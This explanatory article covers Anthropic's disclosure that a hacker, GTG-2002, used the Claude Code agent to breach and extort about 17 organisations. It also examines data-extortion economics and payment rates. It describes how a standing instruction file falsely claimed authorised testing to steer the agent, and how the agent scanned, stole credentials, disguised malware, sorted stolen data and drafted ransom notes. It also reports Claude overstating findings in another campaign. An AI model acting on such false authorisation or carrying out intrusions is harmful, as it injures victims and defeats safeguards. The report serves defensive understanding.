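# How a hacker used Claude to breach and extort organisations, and how Anthropic shut the operation down

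## What Anthropic disclosed in August 2025

On 27 August 2025 Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude family of AI models, announced that it had shut down a hacker who was using its coding agent, Claude Code, to steal from organisations and extort them. Claude Code runs commands on a user's computer from instructions in ordinary language. The hacker used it to break into networks, copy confidential files and demand cryptocurrency for keeping them private. Anthropic said the hacker had at least 17 targets, including healthcare organisations, emergency services, and government and religious institutions. The company banned the hacker's accounts when it discovered the operation, but by then the hacker had already breached organisations and taken their data.

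The announcement summarised Anthropic's longer *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), which came out the same day and opens with this case, the first of ten. According to the announcement, the hacker "targeted" 17 organisations, while the report describes the operation as "potentially affecting" that many "in just the last month". Neither wording means that the hacker stole data from all 17. The total number of targets may also be higher, since Gizmodo reported that the operation ran for more than three months.

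Anthropic also mentions a defence contractor and a financial institution among the victims, both outside the four headline sectors. The hacker stole medical records and patient information, bank account details and other financial information, social security numbers and government login credentials from the victims as a group. The stolen material also included documents controlled under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, the American rules on exporting military technology.

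Anthropic says the ransom notes demanded between $75,000 and $500,000 in Bitcoin, though elsewhere in the same document it says demands occasionally exceeded $500,000. Gizmodo reported that it remained unclear how many victims paid, and how much.

Criminals had stolen and ransomed data long before this, but Anthropic believed the hacker had handed work to an AI model to an unprecedented degree. Jacob Klein, who heads the company's threat intelligence team, told The Verge in an interview quoted by OODA Loop that one person with agentic systems could now do what might otherwise have taken a team of sophisticated attackers.

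### Claude, Claude Code and agents

Claude is a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text that generates replies to the text it receives. Most people use such models as chatbots. Companies can also connect Claude to their own software, and programmers can use it through Claude Code, which Anthropic describes as a tool that "lives in your terminal", the window where a user types commands to the computer. Earlier coding assistants mostly completed lines of code as the programmer typed. PPC Land explains that Claude Code, by contrast, could read and change files and run commands on the machine.

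A chatbot produces text, and a person has to act on it. For example, a programmer whose program crashes might paste the error message into a chatbot, copy the suggested correction into her file and run the program again. If it still crashes, she tells the chatbot what happened. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) describes this early use of chatbots, in which the human did the copying and pasting, as a replacement for cheat sheets and question-and-answer sites.

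An agent takes over the programmer's side of that exchange. Hughes and colleagues trace agentic coding tools to two developments. First, developers trained models to generate short structured requests alongside ordinary text and code, such as an instruction to read a certain file or write certain lines into it. They then built software that supplies the model with relevant files, scans its output for these requests and carries them out. Run in a loop, the two parts make an agent, which the programmer may start by typing a single sentence. The software opens a requested file and passes the contents to the model, the model generates a correction, and the software saves it and runs the program. If there is a new error message, the software passes it back to the model for another attempt.

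The technique was fairly new at the time of the attacks. *On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing* (Happe, 2025), a review of how security testers use language models, reports that models gained the ability to make these structured requests in 2024, and that this ability and more regular output formats made agents possible. Agents can also break a general goal into smaller tasks and revise the plan as results come in. The person then acts as a supervisor who sets the goal and judges the outcome, according to *Vibe Coding vs. Agentic Coding* (2025). Coding tools of this type have permission prompts that let the user approve or refuse a command or a deletion before it happens.

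This loop also works for tasks other than programming. An agent that can run commands on a computer can run the ones a network administrator or an intruder would use. A chatbot could always describe parts of an intrusion to someone able to carry them out, but an agent can also carry them out itself. The hacker used Claude Code in this way, from searching for vulnerable targets to writing the ransom notes.

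### Data extortion and ransomware

Many news readers know digital extortion through ransomware, malicious software that encrypts a victim's files so the victim can no longer read them. The attacker then offers to sell the key. A hospital may lose its appointment system and patient records within minutes, and it feels pressure to pay because its work has stopped. An organisation with good backups can sometimes restore its systems and refuse to pay.

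In data extortion, the attacker copies files out of the network (exfiltration) and threatens to publish or sell them. The victim's computers may keep working normally. Backups don't protect the victim, because the harm comes from other people reading the files. A victim who pays gets only the criminal's promise to delete the stolen copy, with no way to check. The threat is most serious for organisations that hold other people's secrets, such as patients' diagnoses or donors' names, which helps explain why the sectors on Anthropic's list are attractive targets. Some criminals both steal and encrypt data, but according to Anthropic, the hacker in this case relied on the threat of exposure and did not encrypt the victims' data.

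### Threat intelligence and the label GTG-2002

Threat intelligence is the work of establishing who is attacking, by what methods and against whom. Security companies have sold it for years, usually working backwards from traces on victims' machines. A company that runs an AI model instead sees the instructions the attacker gave and what the model generated in response. Anthropic's threat intelligence team investigates real cases of misuse and works with the company's Safeguards organisation to improve its defences. After an investigation, Anthropic may ban accounts, add new automated screens and share technical traces with outside partners.

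An earlier Anthropic report, *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025), called the company's intelligence programme a "safety net" for harms that its standard large-scale detection misses. The team does not do the routine filtering itself. Anthropic later analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for breaking its rules on cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It had identified them through automated safeguards and the team's investigations.

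Anthropic tracks the extortionist as GTG-2002. GTG stands for "Generative Threat Group", which Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) defines as the company's internal designation for an actor it has observed abusing AI. Such labels are common in the security trade, and each company tends to keep its own set. One North Korean operation in the August 2025 document, for example, is known as Famous Chollima, DEV#POPPER and UNC5342. Labels let investigators link activity before they know who is responsible. The word "group" doesn't necessarily mean several people. Klein said, according to Gizmodo, that the extortion campaign appeared to come from an individual hacker outside the United States.

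Anthropic identified the hacker only by this label and did not name the victims, so readers cannot match the 17 organisations to breaches that became public in other ways. Anthropic states that its own team wrote the document's ransom note as an illustration, after analysing files from the real operation. It marks the other examples, including the attack summaries, as simulated too.

### Where the term "vibe hacking" came from

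Anthropic gave the case the heading "vibe hacking", which echoes "vibe coding", a term that Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and co-founder of OpenAI, introduced in a post on X on 2 February 2025. He described a new way of programming in which "you fully give in to the vibes" and forget that the code exists, as quoted in *Vibe Coding* (2026). The programmer describes what the software should do, lets a model write it and checks only whether the result seems to work. A month later, the software developer Simon Willison insisted that someone who reviews, tests and understands every line the model writes is not vibe coding, but common usage ignored the distinction. Collins Dictionary made the term its word of the year for 2025. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha et al., 2026) uses it for any software development conducted mainly in natural language, however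 closely a human checks the code.

The hacking version followed within months. Security researchers were already using the term before Anthropic's announcement, and Anthropic attributes it to them, although Constellation Research's *Anthropic* (2025), an analyst firm's article published on the day of the announcement, credits the company with introducing it. In July 2025 Happe described "vibe-hacking" as an established term among people who test networks for weaknesses with the owner's consent. It meant handing tedious tasks to a language model in conversation, with a human still in the loop, which Happe considered a safety feature. Happe also expected the tasks to grow. According to the review, once the instruction is simply to hack a given system, conversational use and fully autonomous hacking converge.

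Anthropic applies "vibe hacking" to coding agents that actively carry out operations on victims' networks. This is close to the term's current general meaning, which is giving an agent a broad goal in an intrusion and letting it work out and execute the steps. The word "vibe" suggests an attacker who neither knows nor cares how the break-in happens. That fits GTG-2002 only loosely, because the hacker gave Claude Code written guidance on preferred methods, although Anthropic says the agent still made tactical and strategic decisions of its own.

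### Anthropic's reports on misuse

The August document is part of a series, and other AI companies publish similar accounts. In its coverage of the Claude case, The Japan Times (2025) reported that OpenAI had earlier disclosed that a group with ties to China posed as one of its users to send deceptive emails to its staff. Happe read the abuse reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had issued up to mid-2025 and found similar uses in all of them. Attackers used models to look things up, write and debug malware, and compose fraudulent messages. The models made known methods faster, but Happe saw no sign of new ones.

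Anthropic's first report of 2025 largely matches that description. Its most novel case was a commercial influence operation in which Claude decided when more than a hundred fake social-media accounts should comment, like or share. The report also covered a novice building malicious software and a person trying to get into security cameras with leaked passwords. Anthropic had not confirmed that anyone had used the tools in either case. Four months later, Anthropic described an agent working inside victims' networks.

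The dates of the reports in this series are easy to confuse. The one labelled "March 2025" appeared in late April. Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) covered the latest report on the day of its release, and news of that report sometimes gets mixed up with the extortion case of the year before. The latest report covers cases that Anthropic disrupted from December 2025 onwards, months after it had banned GTG-2002. Anthropic calls these its most notable and novel cases rather than typical misuse, so the number of cases in a report doesn't show how common such misuse is.

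- 23 April 2025 (labelled March 2025): Anthropic describes the influence operation, along with password theft, recruitment fraud and the novice's malicious software.
- 27 August 2025: Anthropic discloses the GTG-2002 extortion campaign and nine other cases.
- 13 November 2025: Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) deals with a single suspected state-sponsored operation, GTG-1002.
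- 10 September 2026: Anthropic reports on operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in seven areas that range from hacking and fraud to surveillance and weapons development.

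## How the hacker used a coding agent to break in

An intrusion takes many small steps, and the result of each affects what the intruder can try next. Someone who has just entered a company's network doesn't know which computers are on it, which of them hold anything valuable or which passwords work where. They find out by looking around, trying something, reading the response and trying again. Programmers look for bugs in much the same way, so a coding agent suited this work too.

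### The agent's working loop

Claude Code works through an intrusion in the same loop it uses for programming tasks. Anthropic's documentation, *How Claude Code works*, divides the loop into gathering context, taking action and checking the result. The agent can chain dozens of actions together, and the user can interrupt at any point to add information or change direction.

Suppose an intruder tells a coding agent to find the financial records on a network it can already reach. The agent runs a command that lists the computers there, and the software passes the list to the model as text. The model picks a computer whose name suggests the accounts department, and the agent tries to log in with a password from an earlier step. The login fails. The error message also goes back to the model as text, and the model generates another attempt, perhaps with a different account, without the intruder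 typing anything beyond the original sentence. An ordinary script would follow steps its author had fixed beforehand, and it would probably stop at the first response the author hadn't expected.

In this loop, the model works only from the text in its context window, which limits how much it can take into account at once. The window holds the conversation, the contents of opened files and the output of commands, and it fills up during a long task. Claude Code then condenses the older material into a summary, which keeps the user's requests but may lose detailed instructions from early on. A new session starts without the earlier conversation. A hacker attacking one organisation after another would therefore have to keep explaining the same things.

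### The standing instruction file

Programmers have this problem too, and Claude Code lets them solve it by writing instructions in a plain-text file, which the software loads at the start of every session. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* recommends using the file for anything the user would otherwise have to re-explain, or that a new teammate would need to know. A typical file might describe how a project's folders are organised and tell the agent to run the tests before saving a change.

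The hacker used the file for the same purpose. According to Anthropic's August report, the file contained detailed attack methods and a method for prioritising targets. The report's simulated version also has a seven-step checklist for each new network, instructions for keeping logs and a request to communicate in Russian. The file also contained the false claim that the hacker was doing authorised security testing, so every session began with that claim.

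Anthropic says this arrangement let the agent standardise its attacks while adapting to each organisation's network and defences. The hacker could move to a new victim without writing new instructions, and the agent would start from the same methods and priorities.

The model takes the instructions in a standing instruction file into account along with everything else in its context window. Anthropic describes them as "context, not enforced configuration". The model follows specific instructions more consistently than vague ones, and long files less reliably than short ones. If two instructions contradict each other, it may pick one arbitrarily. The hacker's file therefore influenced every session but didn't determine each step in advance.

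### Finding targets

Anthropic divides the operation into five phases, ending with the ransom demand. The hacker first needed a way into an organisation's network. Many organisations let employees work from home through a virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted connection to the office network. The equipment that accepts these connections has to be reachable from the internet, so strangers can reach it too. If it has a known flaw that the organisation hasn't fixed, they may be able to get in.

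The hacker supplied the methods and a scheme for ranking targets, and so decided, at least in general terms, which targets were attractive. Claude Code scanned thousands of these remote-access endpoints for vulnerable systems and wrote scripts that collected technical information about them. It produced a list of potential entry points around the world, organised by country and type of technology. Anthropic says the agent identified vulnerable systems "with high success rates", but gives no figure.

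Anthropic calls the targeting opportunistic. An opportunistic attacker finds weak systems first and then learns who owns them, rather than starting with a particular ministry or company as a spy usually does. In one of the August report's simulated examples, the hacker asks the agent to connect to several remote-access points and identify the organisations behind them. The example then lists several businesses as abandoned targets, and the work concentrates on a government financial institution.

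This approach suits an extortionist, who can make money from almost any organisation that has private files and the means to pay. Trying one more address takes very little effort, while breaking into a well-defended organisation chosen in advance may take months and fail. Criminals worked this way before they had AI agents. According to IBTimes UK's *Cybercriminals are adopting a 'ransomware as a service' model*, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and National Crime Agency found in 2023 that criminals mostly chose their victims opportunistically. Anthropic also wrote in its September 2026 report that such attackers have historically scanned broadly for unpatched systems.

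An opportunistic attacker has to work in an unfamiliar network with each new victim, which may have old equipment the attacker has never seen or an unusual arrangement of accounts. Anthropic argues in the 2026 report that AI has made such differences trivial to understand and adjust to. Anthropic bases this on later cases with newer models, but the same advantage would have helped GTG-2002, who moved between hospitals, government bodies and a defence contractor.

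The hacker chose targets opportunistically. Healthcare and emergency services may be among the victims because they had exposed equipment and their files ranked highly under the hacker's priorities, so their presence doesn't show that the hacker set out to attack them.

### Entry and stolen credentials

In the second phase, the hacker tried to move from the edge of a victim's network to control over much of it. This required credentials, which are user names with passwords or other proofs of identity. An ordinary employee's credentials open only a few systems, so intruders look for an administrator's, which can open nearly all of them. They use each new set to reach more computers, a process called lateral movement.

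Anthropic's accounts differ somewhat on how the hacker first gained access. The August report emphasises the agent's scanning, but Anthropic wrote in its November 2025 report on the GTG-1002 espionage campaign that the extortion intrusions began with compromised VPNs. In one of the simulated summaries from August, the hacker also asks the agent to breach a company with "supplied access details". The accounts are compatible, since the scanning may have led to some of the compromised connections and the hacker may have got others elsewhere. Anthropic hasn't explained where the supplied details came from.

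Once inside, Claude Code scanned the network and identified its critical systems, including databases and the central servers that check passwords. It extracted several sets of credentials and helped the hacker attack accounts across different parts of the network. It could also track which credentials the hacker already held. A simulated report on one victim lists full administrative control, hundreds of user credentials and access to the main business systems.

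The hacker seems to have stayed closely involved during this phase. Anthropic says the agent provided "real-time assistance during live network penetration operations" and gave guidance on gaining higher privileges and moving between computers, which implies that someone was there to use the guidance. Elsewhere in the same report, Anthropic says Claude performed "on-keyboard" operations, which involve typing commands into the victim's systems. Both descriptions could fit one session, with the agent running most commands itself and the hacker stepping in to ask for advice or change the goal. Anthropic doesn't describe the division of work in any more detail.

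### Malicious software

The hacker also needed software to keep a connection open between the victim's network and the hacker's own computer. Security products recognise the common programs that do this, so the hacker asked Claude Code to change an existing one so that the security software on victims' machines would not detect it. Claude Code produced altered versions and also wrote a new program that did the same job without using any of the original's code.

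When some of the early attempts failed, Claude Code offered other techniques, and the hacker ended up with several custom programs and fallback methods. This is the same loop as before, except that the agent worked from the security product's reaction instead of a programmer's error message. The hacker decided what the software was for and asked for the disguises. Anthropic concludes that the agent lowered the technical barrier to creating working attack tools.

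Some of this may not deserve to be called hacking. Hughes and colleagues call "vibe hacking" a misleading term because most of what the language model does is fairly basic programming. They add that most cybercrime relies on ready-made code and that the criminal underground rarely discovers new kinds of vulnerability. This objection fits the third phase fairly well, because a program that passes traffic between two computers is ordinary software, and Anthropic doesn't report that the agent found any previously unknown flaw. It fits the second phase less well, because an agent that collects passwords inside a hospital's network and uses them to go further is doing what people normally mean by hacking.

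### Exfiltration and sorting

In the fourth phase, the agent copied data out of the victims' networks and organised it. The hacker provided the access gained earlier and some idea of what to look for. In one simulated example, the hacker's requests included locating financial systems, finding where the victim stored its data and obtaining citizens' records. The agent then had to work out which machines and folders matched those requests.

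Claude Code extracted thousands of individual records from multiple organisations. It also analysed the material and sorted it by how the hacker could make money from it. The sorted data later went into the ransom demands. According to Anthropic, the agent let the hacker do this to several victims at once.

Sorting stolen files takes a lot of time. A medium-sized organisation has huge numbers of files, and most are worthless to a thief. Someone has to read enough of them to find the payroll or the patient list, possibly in a foreign language and in a format that only one accounting program uses. Language models do this reading quickly. Hughes and colleagues consider "boring" logistical work one of the main things that keep criminal businesses from growing, although they mostly mean administration, customer management and turning proceeds into cash.

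If a later espionage case is any guide, the hacker still needed to check Claude's output. Anthropic found that in that campaign, GTG-1002, Claude frequently overstated its findings. It sometimes reported credentials that didn't work, or presented publicly available information as an important discovery. Such errors can affect later steps, because the model bases each step on the previous result. Anthropic didn't describe similar errors in the extortion case, but that hacker, GTG-2002, was using an earlier version of the same technology.

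### Comparison with a criminal crew

Internal messages from Conti, a ransomware group, give the best picture of the team that such a campaign might otherwise have needed. A Ukrainian security researcher leaked the messages in February 2022, and Gray, Cable and colleagues (2023) analysed more than 168,000 of them, from 463 user names, in *Money Over Morals*. The researchers describe an industry that divides its work into management, software development, gaining access to victims and negotiation. Core staff typically earn salaries, while partners known as affiliates carry out attacks for a share of the ransom.

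Check Point Research's *Leaks of Conti Ransomware Group* (2022) describes the group's structure in more detail. Conti had a human resources department, coders, specialists who disguised malicious software and testers who checked it against security products. An offensive team used initial access to a victim's network to take control of the whole network. Conti's researchers then looked up the victim's line of business and annual revenue so that the group could set a realistic ransom. GTG-2002 gave much of this work to the agent.

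| Work | Conti | GTG-2002 campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Setting aims and priorities | Senior bosses and team managers | The hacker |
| Finding a way in | In-house specialists or outside sellers of access | The agent scanned for weak systems; the hacker apparently supplied some access |
| Moving through the network | Offensive team | The agent, under the hacker's direction |
| Writing and disguising software | Coders, disguise specialists and testers | The agent, at the hacker's request |
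| Studying the victim's finances | Researchers | The agent |
| Dealing with the victim | Negotiators | The agent drafted the notes; Anthropic describes no negotiations |

A crew is expensive and difficult to run. Gray and colleagues traced about $21.9 million in salary payments. Check Point Research found that Conti fined coders for poor performance and kept its offensive team on call over the New Year holiday, because a victim might notice the breach in time if a member was absent. Recruitment was a constant struggle. Someone working alone with an agent has no payroll, no hiring and no colleagues who might leak the group's messages.

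Conti also hid the purpose of the work from some of the people doing it. A manager told one candidate that the company mainly made software for penetration testers, whom organisations pay to test their defences. Another programmer, who had probably built part of a well-known piece of malware, thought he was working on a system for analysing advertisements. Conti's leader explained that a coder might work on a single module without understanding the whole project. If the coder later realised what the project was, the group offered a pay rise.

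However, the comparison can overstate the agent's contribution. GTG-2002 did not encrypt anyone's files, so the campaign did not need people to build and maintain encryption software. Lone criminals also had other ways to avoid hiring a crew. Hughes and colleagues describe how cybercrime has become a service industry since the 2000s, with some groups specialising in access to compromised systems and others renting out infrastructure. The 2023 NCSC white paper *Ransomware, extortion and the cyber crime ecosystem*, by the two British agencies, said that criminals no longer needed advanced knowledge of computing because they could use software to do much of the hard work.

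Before agents, a lone extortionist could buy many of the parts but still had to put them together and operate them in each victim's network. The coding agent took over that work. Hughes and colleagues imagine a further step, a "crime-gang-in-a-box" that someone could sell to other criminals for passive income. GTG-2002 had not reached that point, since the hacker was still running the operation.

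### Who made the decisions

Anthropic says in the August report that the operation used Claude Code "to make both tactical and strategic decisions", such as how best to penetrate networks, which data to take and how to word the extortion demands. Anthropic also plays down the hacker's standing instruction file, calling it "simply a preferential guide".

Anthropic's announcement said that Claude "was allowed to make" these decisions, which implies that a person allowed it. Some press coverage went further, including The Hacker News (2025), which reported that Claude made them "on its own". The difference matters because someone can make a real decision within limits set by another person, as when an employee chooses a supplier but someone else has decided how much to spend and on what.

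The hacker's file left the agent plenty of room to make decisions, because it gave general methods for networks that neither the hacker nor the agent had seen. A checklist can include finding the most important servers, but it can't specify which of a hospital's machines those are, or what to do when a certain password fails. The hacker may have settled some of these questions by typing further instructions during the intrusion, but Anthropic's description of the scanning, credential theft and sorting suggests that the agent settled many of them.

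The word "strategic" is harder to defend for the first four phases. Strategy usually means choosing aims and an overall plan for reaching them. The hacker decided to make money by extortion, chose the general methods and ranked the kinds of target. Choosing a route through a network or which files to copy is tactical, however much skill it takes. The agent came closer to strategy in the fifth phase, when it proposed different ways to make money from each victim.

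A second measure of the agent's independence is what it could do without permission. Jha et al. grade coding agents by this and by what the human must still approve. Anthropic's simulated summary of a session suggests that the agent had a lot of freedom on that scale. In the summary, it acts immediately, without stopping for confirmation, and moves on to the next victim after finishing with one.

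Yet Anthropic later wrote that humans in the extortion case "remained very much in the loop directing operations". It contrasted this with GTG-1002, whose operators mainly stepped in to approve important moves, such as starting an attack or using stolen credentials. In one example from that campaign, the agent worked for one to four hours and the human for two to ten minutes. Anthropic has published no such breakdown for the extortion case. If both descriptions of that case are accurate, the hacker probably kept control by giving new instructions as results came in, without having to approve each command.

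OODA Loop quoted Jacob Klein telling The Verge that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end". His remark is consistent with this reading if "executing" means carrying out. The agent took part in every phase and chose many of its own steps inside victims' networks, but a person had picked the crime, written down how to commit it and stayed to direct the work.

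## How stolen files were turned into ransom demands

In the fifth and last phase, the hacker tried to make money from the stolen files, using Claude Code to help decide whom to threaten, what to threaten them with and how much to demand. These decisions depend on the victim. A hospital's patient records create a different kind of pressure from a contractor's weapons documents, and a sum that a bank could easily pay might ruin a small charity.

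### Profit plans

Anthropic says the agent created a tiered strategy for each victim. The agent wrote "profit plans" that listed ways to make money from the same files, including blackmailing the organisation, selling its data to other criminals and extorting the people whose data the hacker held.

Anthropic's simulated example is a plan for making money from data stolen from an organisation with an endowment and donors. The plan first lists what the hacker has, such as budget figures, cash holdings, salaries by department and the donors' giving history. It then estimates how much each option could bring in. The hacker could threaten to reveal the salaries, sell the donor list and report the organisation to regulators. Alternatively, the hacker could contact major donors one by one and threaten to disclose their gifts. The plan recommends starting with the organisation and trying the alternatives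 if it doesn't pay.

Anthropic says the agent made strategic decisions. The plans come closest to this, but they list options and recommend one, which leaves the choice to the person reading them. Anthropic's August report describes demands to organisations, but no completed sales of data and no approaches to individuals.

The estimates in such a plan may be unreliable. The simulated plan includes a probability of success and a "guaranteed" revenue from selling the data, but a victim's accounts don't show how likely its directors are to pay. The data may also be harder to sell than a "guaranteed" figure suggests. Jamie MacColl, a researcher at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, doubts that criminals can make much from the personal data that ransomware groups steal. In RUSI's *New criminal service plans to monetize data stolen by ransomware gangs*, MacColl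 says that attackers are much more interested in corporate data, which they can use for extortion or to get into other systems.

### The demands

Claude Code analysed each victim's stolen financial data to propose a ransom. The demands ranged from $75,000 to more than $500,000 in Bitcoin. Victims had 48 to 72 hours to pay, and penalties increased in steps if they delayed. Each ransom note gave a separate contact address.

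Before this operation, Conti's researchers had also looked up victims' revenue to set ransoms according to what each victim could pay. Stolen financial records are more useful than a revenue figure because they also show how much cash the victim has. Anthropic says the agent calculated "optimal" amounts, but nobody can judge whether they were optimal without knowing which victims paid.

The agent also wrote a different note for each victim, which appeared when the victim's computers started up. The notes contained exact financial figures, the number of employees and threats based on the regulations in the victim's industry. Exact figures from the accounts show that the hacker has the files and has looked at them. The regulatory threats add to the pressure because an organisation that fails to protect patient records or export-controlled documents may face investigations and fines as well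 as the embarrassment of a leak. In one simulated note, the hacker threatens to send a defence contractor's files to government agencies, competitors and newspapers, and presents a six-figure demand as a fraction of what the contractor would otherwise lose.

This kind of threat is weaker than it looks. Paying rarely removes a victim's legal duty to notify regulators and the people affected about the breach, according to Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026), a quarterly review by a company that helps victims respond to extortion.

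### Why reading the files used to limit extortion

Extortionists often don't know what their stolen files are worth. Meurs, Cartwright and Cartwright, in *Double-sided Information Asymmetry in Double Extortion Ransomware*, model extortion as a game in which the victim may not know whether the attacker copied any files, and the attacker finds it hard to estimate their value to the victim. *Ransomware Negotiation* (2025) summarises the result: attackers who can't judge the value expect to earn less, and they demand less. Hoevel (2026), in *Understanding Transactional Uncertainty In Ransomware*, found the same uncertainty in real negotiation chats.

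An attacker can learn more by reading the files, but this takes time and must be repeated for every victim. An attacker who finds a flaw in a popular program can use it against everyone who runs that program. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025), published three months before Anthropic's disclosure, argues that criminals therefore had to choose between studying one rich target closely and making the same generic demand of thousands. Encryption works well for generic demands because most victims want their files back, and the attacker never has to open them. MacColl also says that most ransomware groups go after large numbers of victims and accept that only a fraction will pay, instead of getting the most out of each set of data.

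Carlini and colleagues tested whether language models could do the reading. They used half a million emails from the accounts of 150 employees of Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001. A conventional search tool processed the collection for $1.50 and found just over 300 passwords, but about three in ten of its results were wrong. A language model found more than 600, with fewer than one in twenty wrong. Processing the same collection with the cheapest suitable models cost $60 to $100.

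The researchers then gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, all of each employee's emails and asked it to describe the people that employee was writing to. From details spread across many messages, it correctly identified a man who was having an affair with a coworker. A search for keywords or number patterns would probably have missed this. Processing the full collection this way would have cost several thousand dollars, and the researchers considered some of their attacks still too expensive to use widely. They expected prices to fall, since a small model costing less than a hundredth as much as the original GPT-4 had already beaten it at finding passwords.

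When the researchers translated a sample of the emails into other languages, the number of passwords the model found varied by no more than 6%, while the conventional tool missed most of them in Arabic, Bengali and Mandarin. The model's ability to work across languages would help an extortionist with victims in several countries, as GTG-2002 had.

Anthropic hasn't published how much GTG-2002 spent on having an agent read the stolen files. Finding useful material in them was probably easier than finding evidence of an affair in someone's emails, because budgets, payrolls and donor lists usually have labels and contain the figures an extortionist needs.

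### When an attack pays

For an attacker who cares only about money, an attack is worth making when the chance of payment multiplied by the demand is greater than the cost. In an invented example, a victim has a 5% chance of paying a $75,000 demand, so the average return over many such attacks is $3,750. If each attack costs $5,000 in labour and other expenses, the attacker loses $1,250 on average. If an AI agent does most of the work and the cost falls to $500, the attacker makes $3,250 on average.

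The table adds two less promising victims, also invented. One can pay only $20,000, and the other has just a 1% chance of paying.

| Chance of payment | Demand | Expected return | Result if the attack costs $5,000 | Result if the attack costs $500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $75,000 | $3,750 | Loss of $1,250 | Gain of $3,250 |
| 5% | $20,000 | $1,000 | Loss of $4,000 | Gain of $500 |
| 1% | $75,000 | $750 | Loss of $4,250 | Gain of $250 |

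An attacker who demands $75,000 and spends $5,000 per attack breaks even if one victim in 15 pays. If each attack costs $500, one in 150 is enough. The lower cost makes an attack that would only have broken even profitable, and makes it worth attacking victims who were previously too small or too unlikely to pay.

Anthropic made the same argument in September 2026 about its later cases. It wrote that AI autonomy reduces the skill and labour each campaign needs while leaving the possible payoffs largely unchanged, which "makes previously marginal targets viable" and encourages more attacks with less human attention to each. *Ransomware 3.0* (2025), which describes a research prototype that uses a language model to run a ransomware attack, also predicts that smaller victims will become profitable. One complete run of the prototype cost about $0.70 in model fees. That figure leaves out what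 a real attacker would spend on servers, the time needed to direct the agent and the risk of arrest.

AI might also change attackers' payoffs. The model by Meurs and colleagues implies that an attacker will demand more for valuable files if an agent can tell the attacker what they are worth. Victims might also be more likely to pay if the ransom note mentions the right regulator. But the experts consulted for *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) thought that the size of a ransom depends more on the victim's finances than on the attacker's skill. They did think AI might help attackers choose which data to steal and assess what a victim could pay. The argument that AI lowers costs is stronger than the argument that it raises ransoms, because an agent clearly saves labour, but the victim still decides whether to pay.

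Criminals also may not take advantage of lower costs. Hughes and colleagues saw almost no discussion in cybercrime communities of using coding assistants or agents to expand ransomware or most other existing kinds of crime.

### How often victims pay

Coveware publishes the best regular figures on data extortion, drawn each quarter from its own cases. In the third quarter of 2025, when Anthropic disclosed the GTG-2002 campaign, 19% of Coveware's data-only victims paid, compared with 23% of all victims, according to Help Net Security's *Ransomware, extortion groups adapt as payment rates reach historic lows*. By the second quarter of 2026, the rates had fallen to record lows of 15% for data-only victims and 19% for all victims, according to Coveware by Veeam's *Inside the Economics of Cyber Extortion* (2026). Both rose slightly in the third quarter of 2026, which Coveware considers normal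 variation, and nearly 80% of incidents still ended without payment.

Threats to publish stolen data used to work better. Coveware's *Why zero day downstream mass data extortion campaigns are losing their bite* (2026) estimates that close to 25% of victims paid in the criminal group Clop's first mass data extortion campaign, in 2021. It affected more than 100 organisations and probably earned the group tens of millions of dollars. Coveware explains that victims at the time had trouble working out what attackers had taken, and many saw payment as a practical way to make the problem go away.

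Victims have good reason to doubt hackers' promises to delete stolen data. When British police and the FBI raided the ransomware group LockBit in February 2024, they found data that the group had supposedly deleted after victims paid. In June 2026, a group called Icarus told Klue, a market intelligence company, that it was taking steps to delete the data stolen from it. Another group then posted what appeared to be data from Klue's customers and demanded a ransom.

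Victims who pay often pay large sums. Across all of Coveware's cases, with and without encryption, the median payment was $150,000 in the second quarter of 2026 and $400,000 in the third, while the average fell from about $1.9 million to about $1 million. A few very large payments by law firms, whose stolen client files the attackers had threatened to publish, pushed up the second-quarter average. GTG-2002's demands were therefore within the range that victims pay, although victims may negotiate a demand down.

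GuidePoint Security, another company that negotiates for victims, found a similar payment rate. *Fewer Ransomware Victims Pay. Those Who Do Pay More, GuidePoint Finds* (Hinton, 2026) reports that just under 21% of GuidePoint's 29 clients paid in the third quarter of 2026, down from 50% of 18 clients a year earlier. The average payment rose from $240,000 to $321,000, but the later figure is based on only about six clients. For data theft without encryption, the payments GuidePoint tracked to one group, ShinyHunters, averaged about $600,000 per victim in 2026.

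The type of data stolen seems to affect whether victims pay. Clop named about 71 victims in its latest campaign, but GuidePoint has confirmed no payments. Most of the stolen files were engineering documents and product specifications, which GuidePoint says create less regulatory pressure to pay than customers' personal data. By this reasoning, the patient records that GTG-2002 stole would have given the hacker more leverage than technical files.

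Encryption still appears to put more pressure on victims than the threat of publication. In *State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), a survey by the security company Sophos, 48% of victims whose data the attackers had encrypted paid the ransom. The gap between that figure and Coveware's 15% doesn't measure the effect of encryption, because a survey and a negotiator's caseload cover different groups of victims. But Coveware's own figures also suggest that encryption adds pressure, since victims whose data was stolen but not encrypted paid less often than its victims as a whole.

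If 15% of victims paid, as in Coveware's cases, the $75,000 demand in the invented example would bring in $11,250 on average, so even an attack that cost $5,000 would be profitable on average. But Coveware warns that its cases are not a representative sample, and GuidePoint says its own are unusually severe, which makes victims more likely to consider paying. An organisation that ignores a ransom note may never appear in either company's figures. Attackers also spend time on intrusions that never lead to a demand, so the chance of payment per attempted attack is probably well below 15%, especially for an opportunist.

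There is no public information on whether any GTG-2002 victim paid. Anthropic published only the demands, although Gizmodo's *Chatbot’s Crime Spree Used AI to Grab Bank Details, Social Security Numbers* described the campaign as the most profitable cybercrime scheme involving AI to date.

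## The other misuse cases in the same report

The other nine cases in Anthropic's August 2025 report involve different people with different aims, and Anthropic doesn't link any of them to GTG-2002. In one case, Anthropic stopped a North Korean hacking group at sign-up, so Claude gave it no help.

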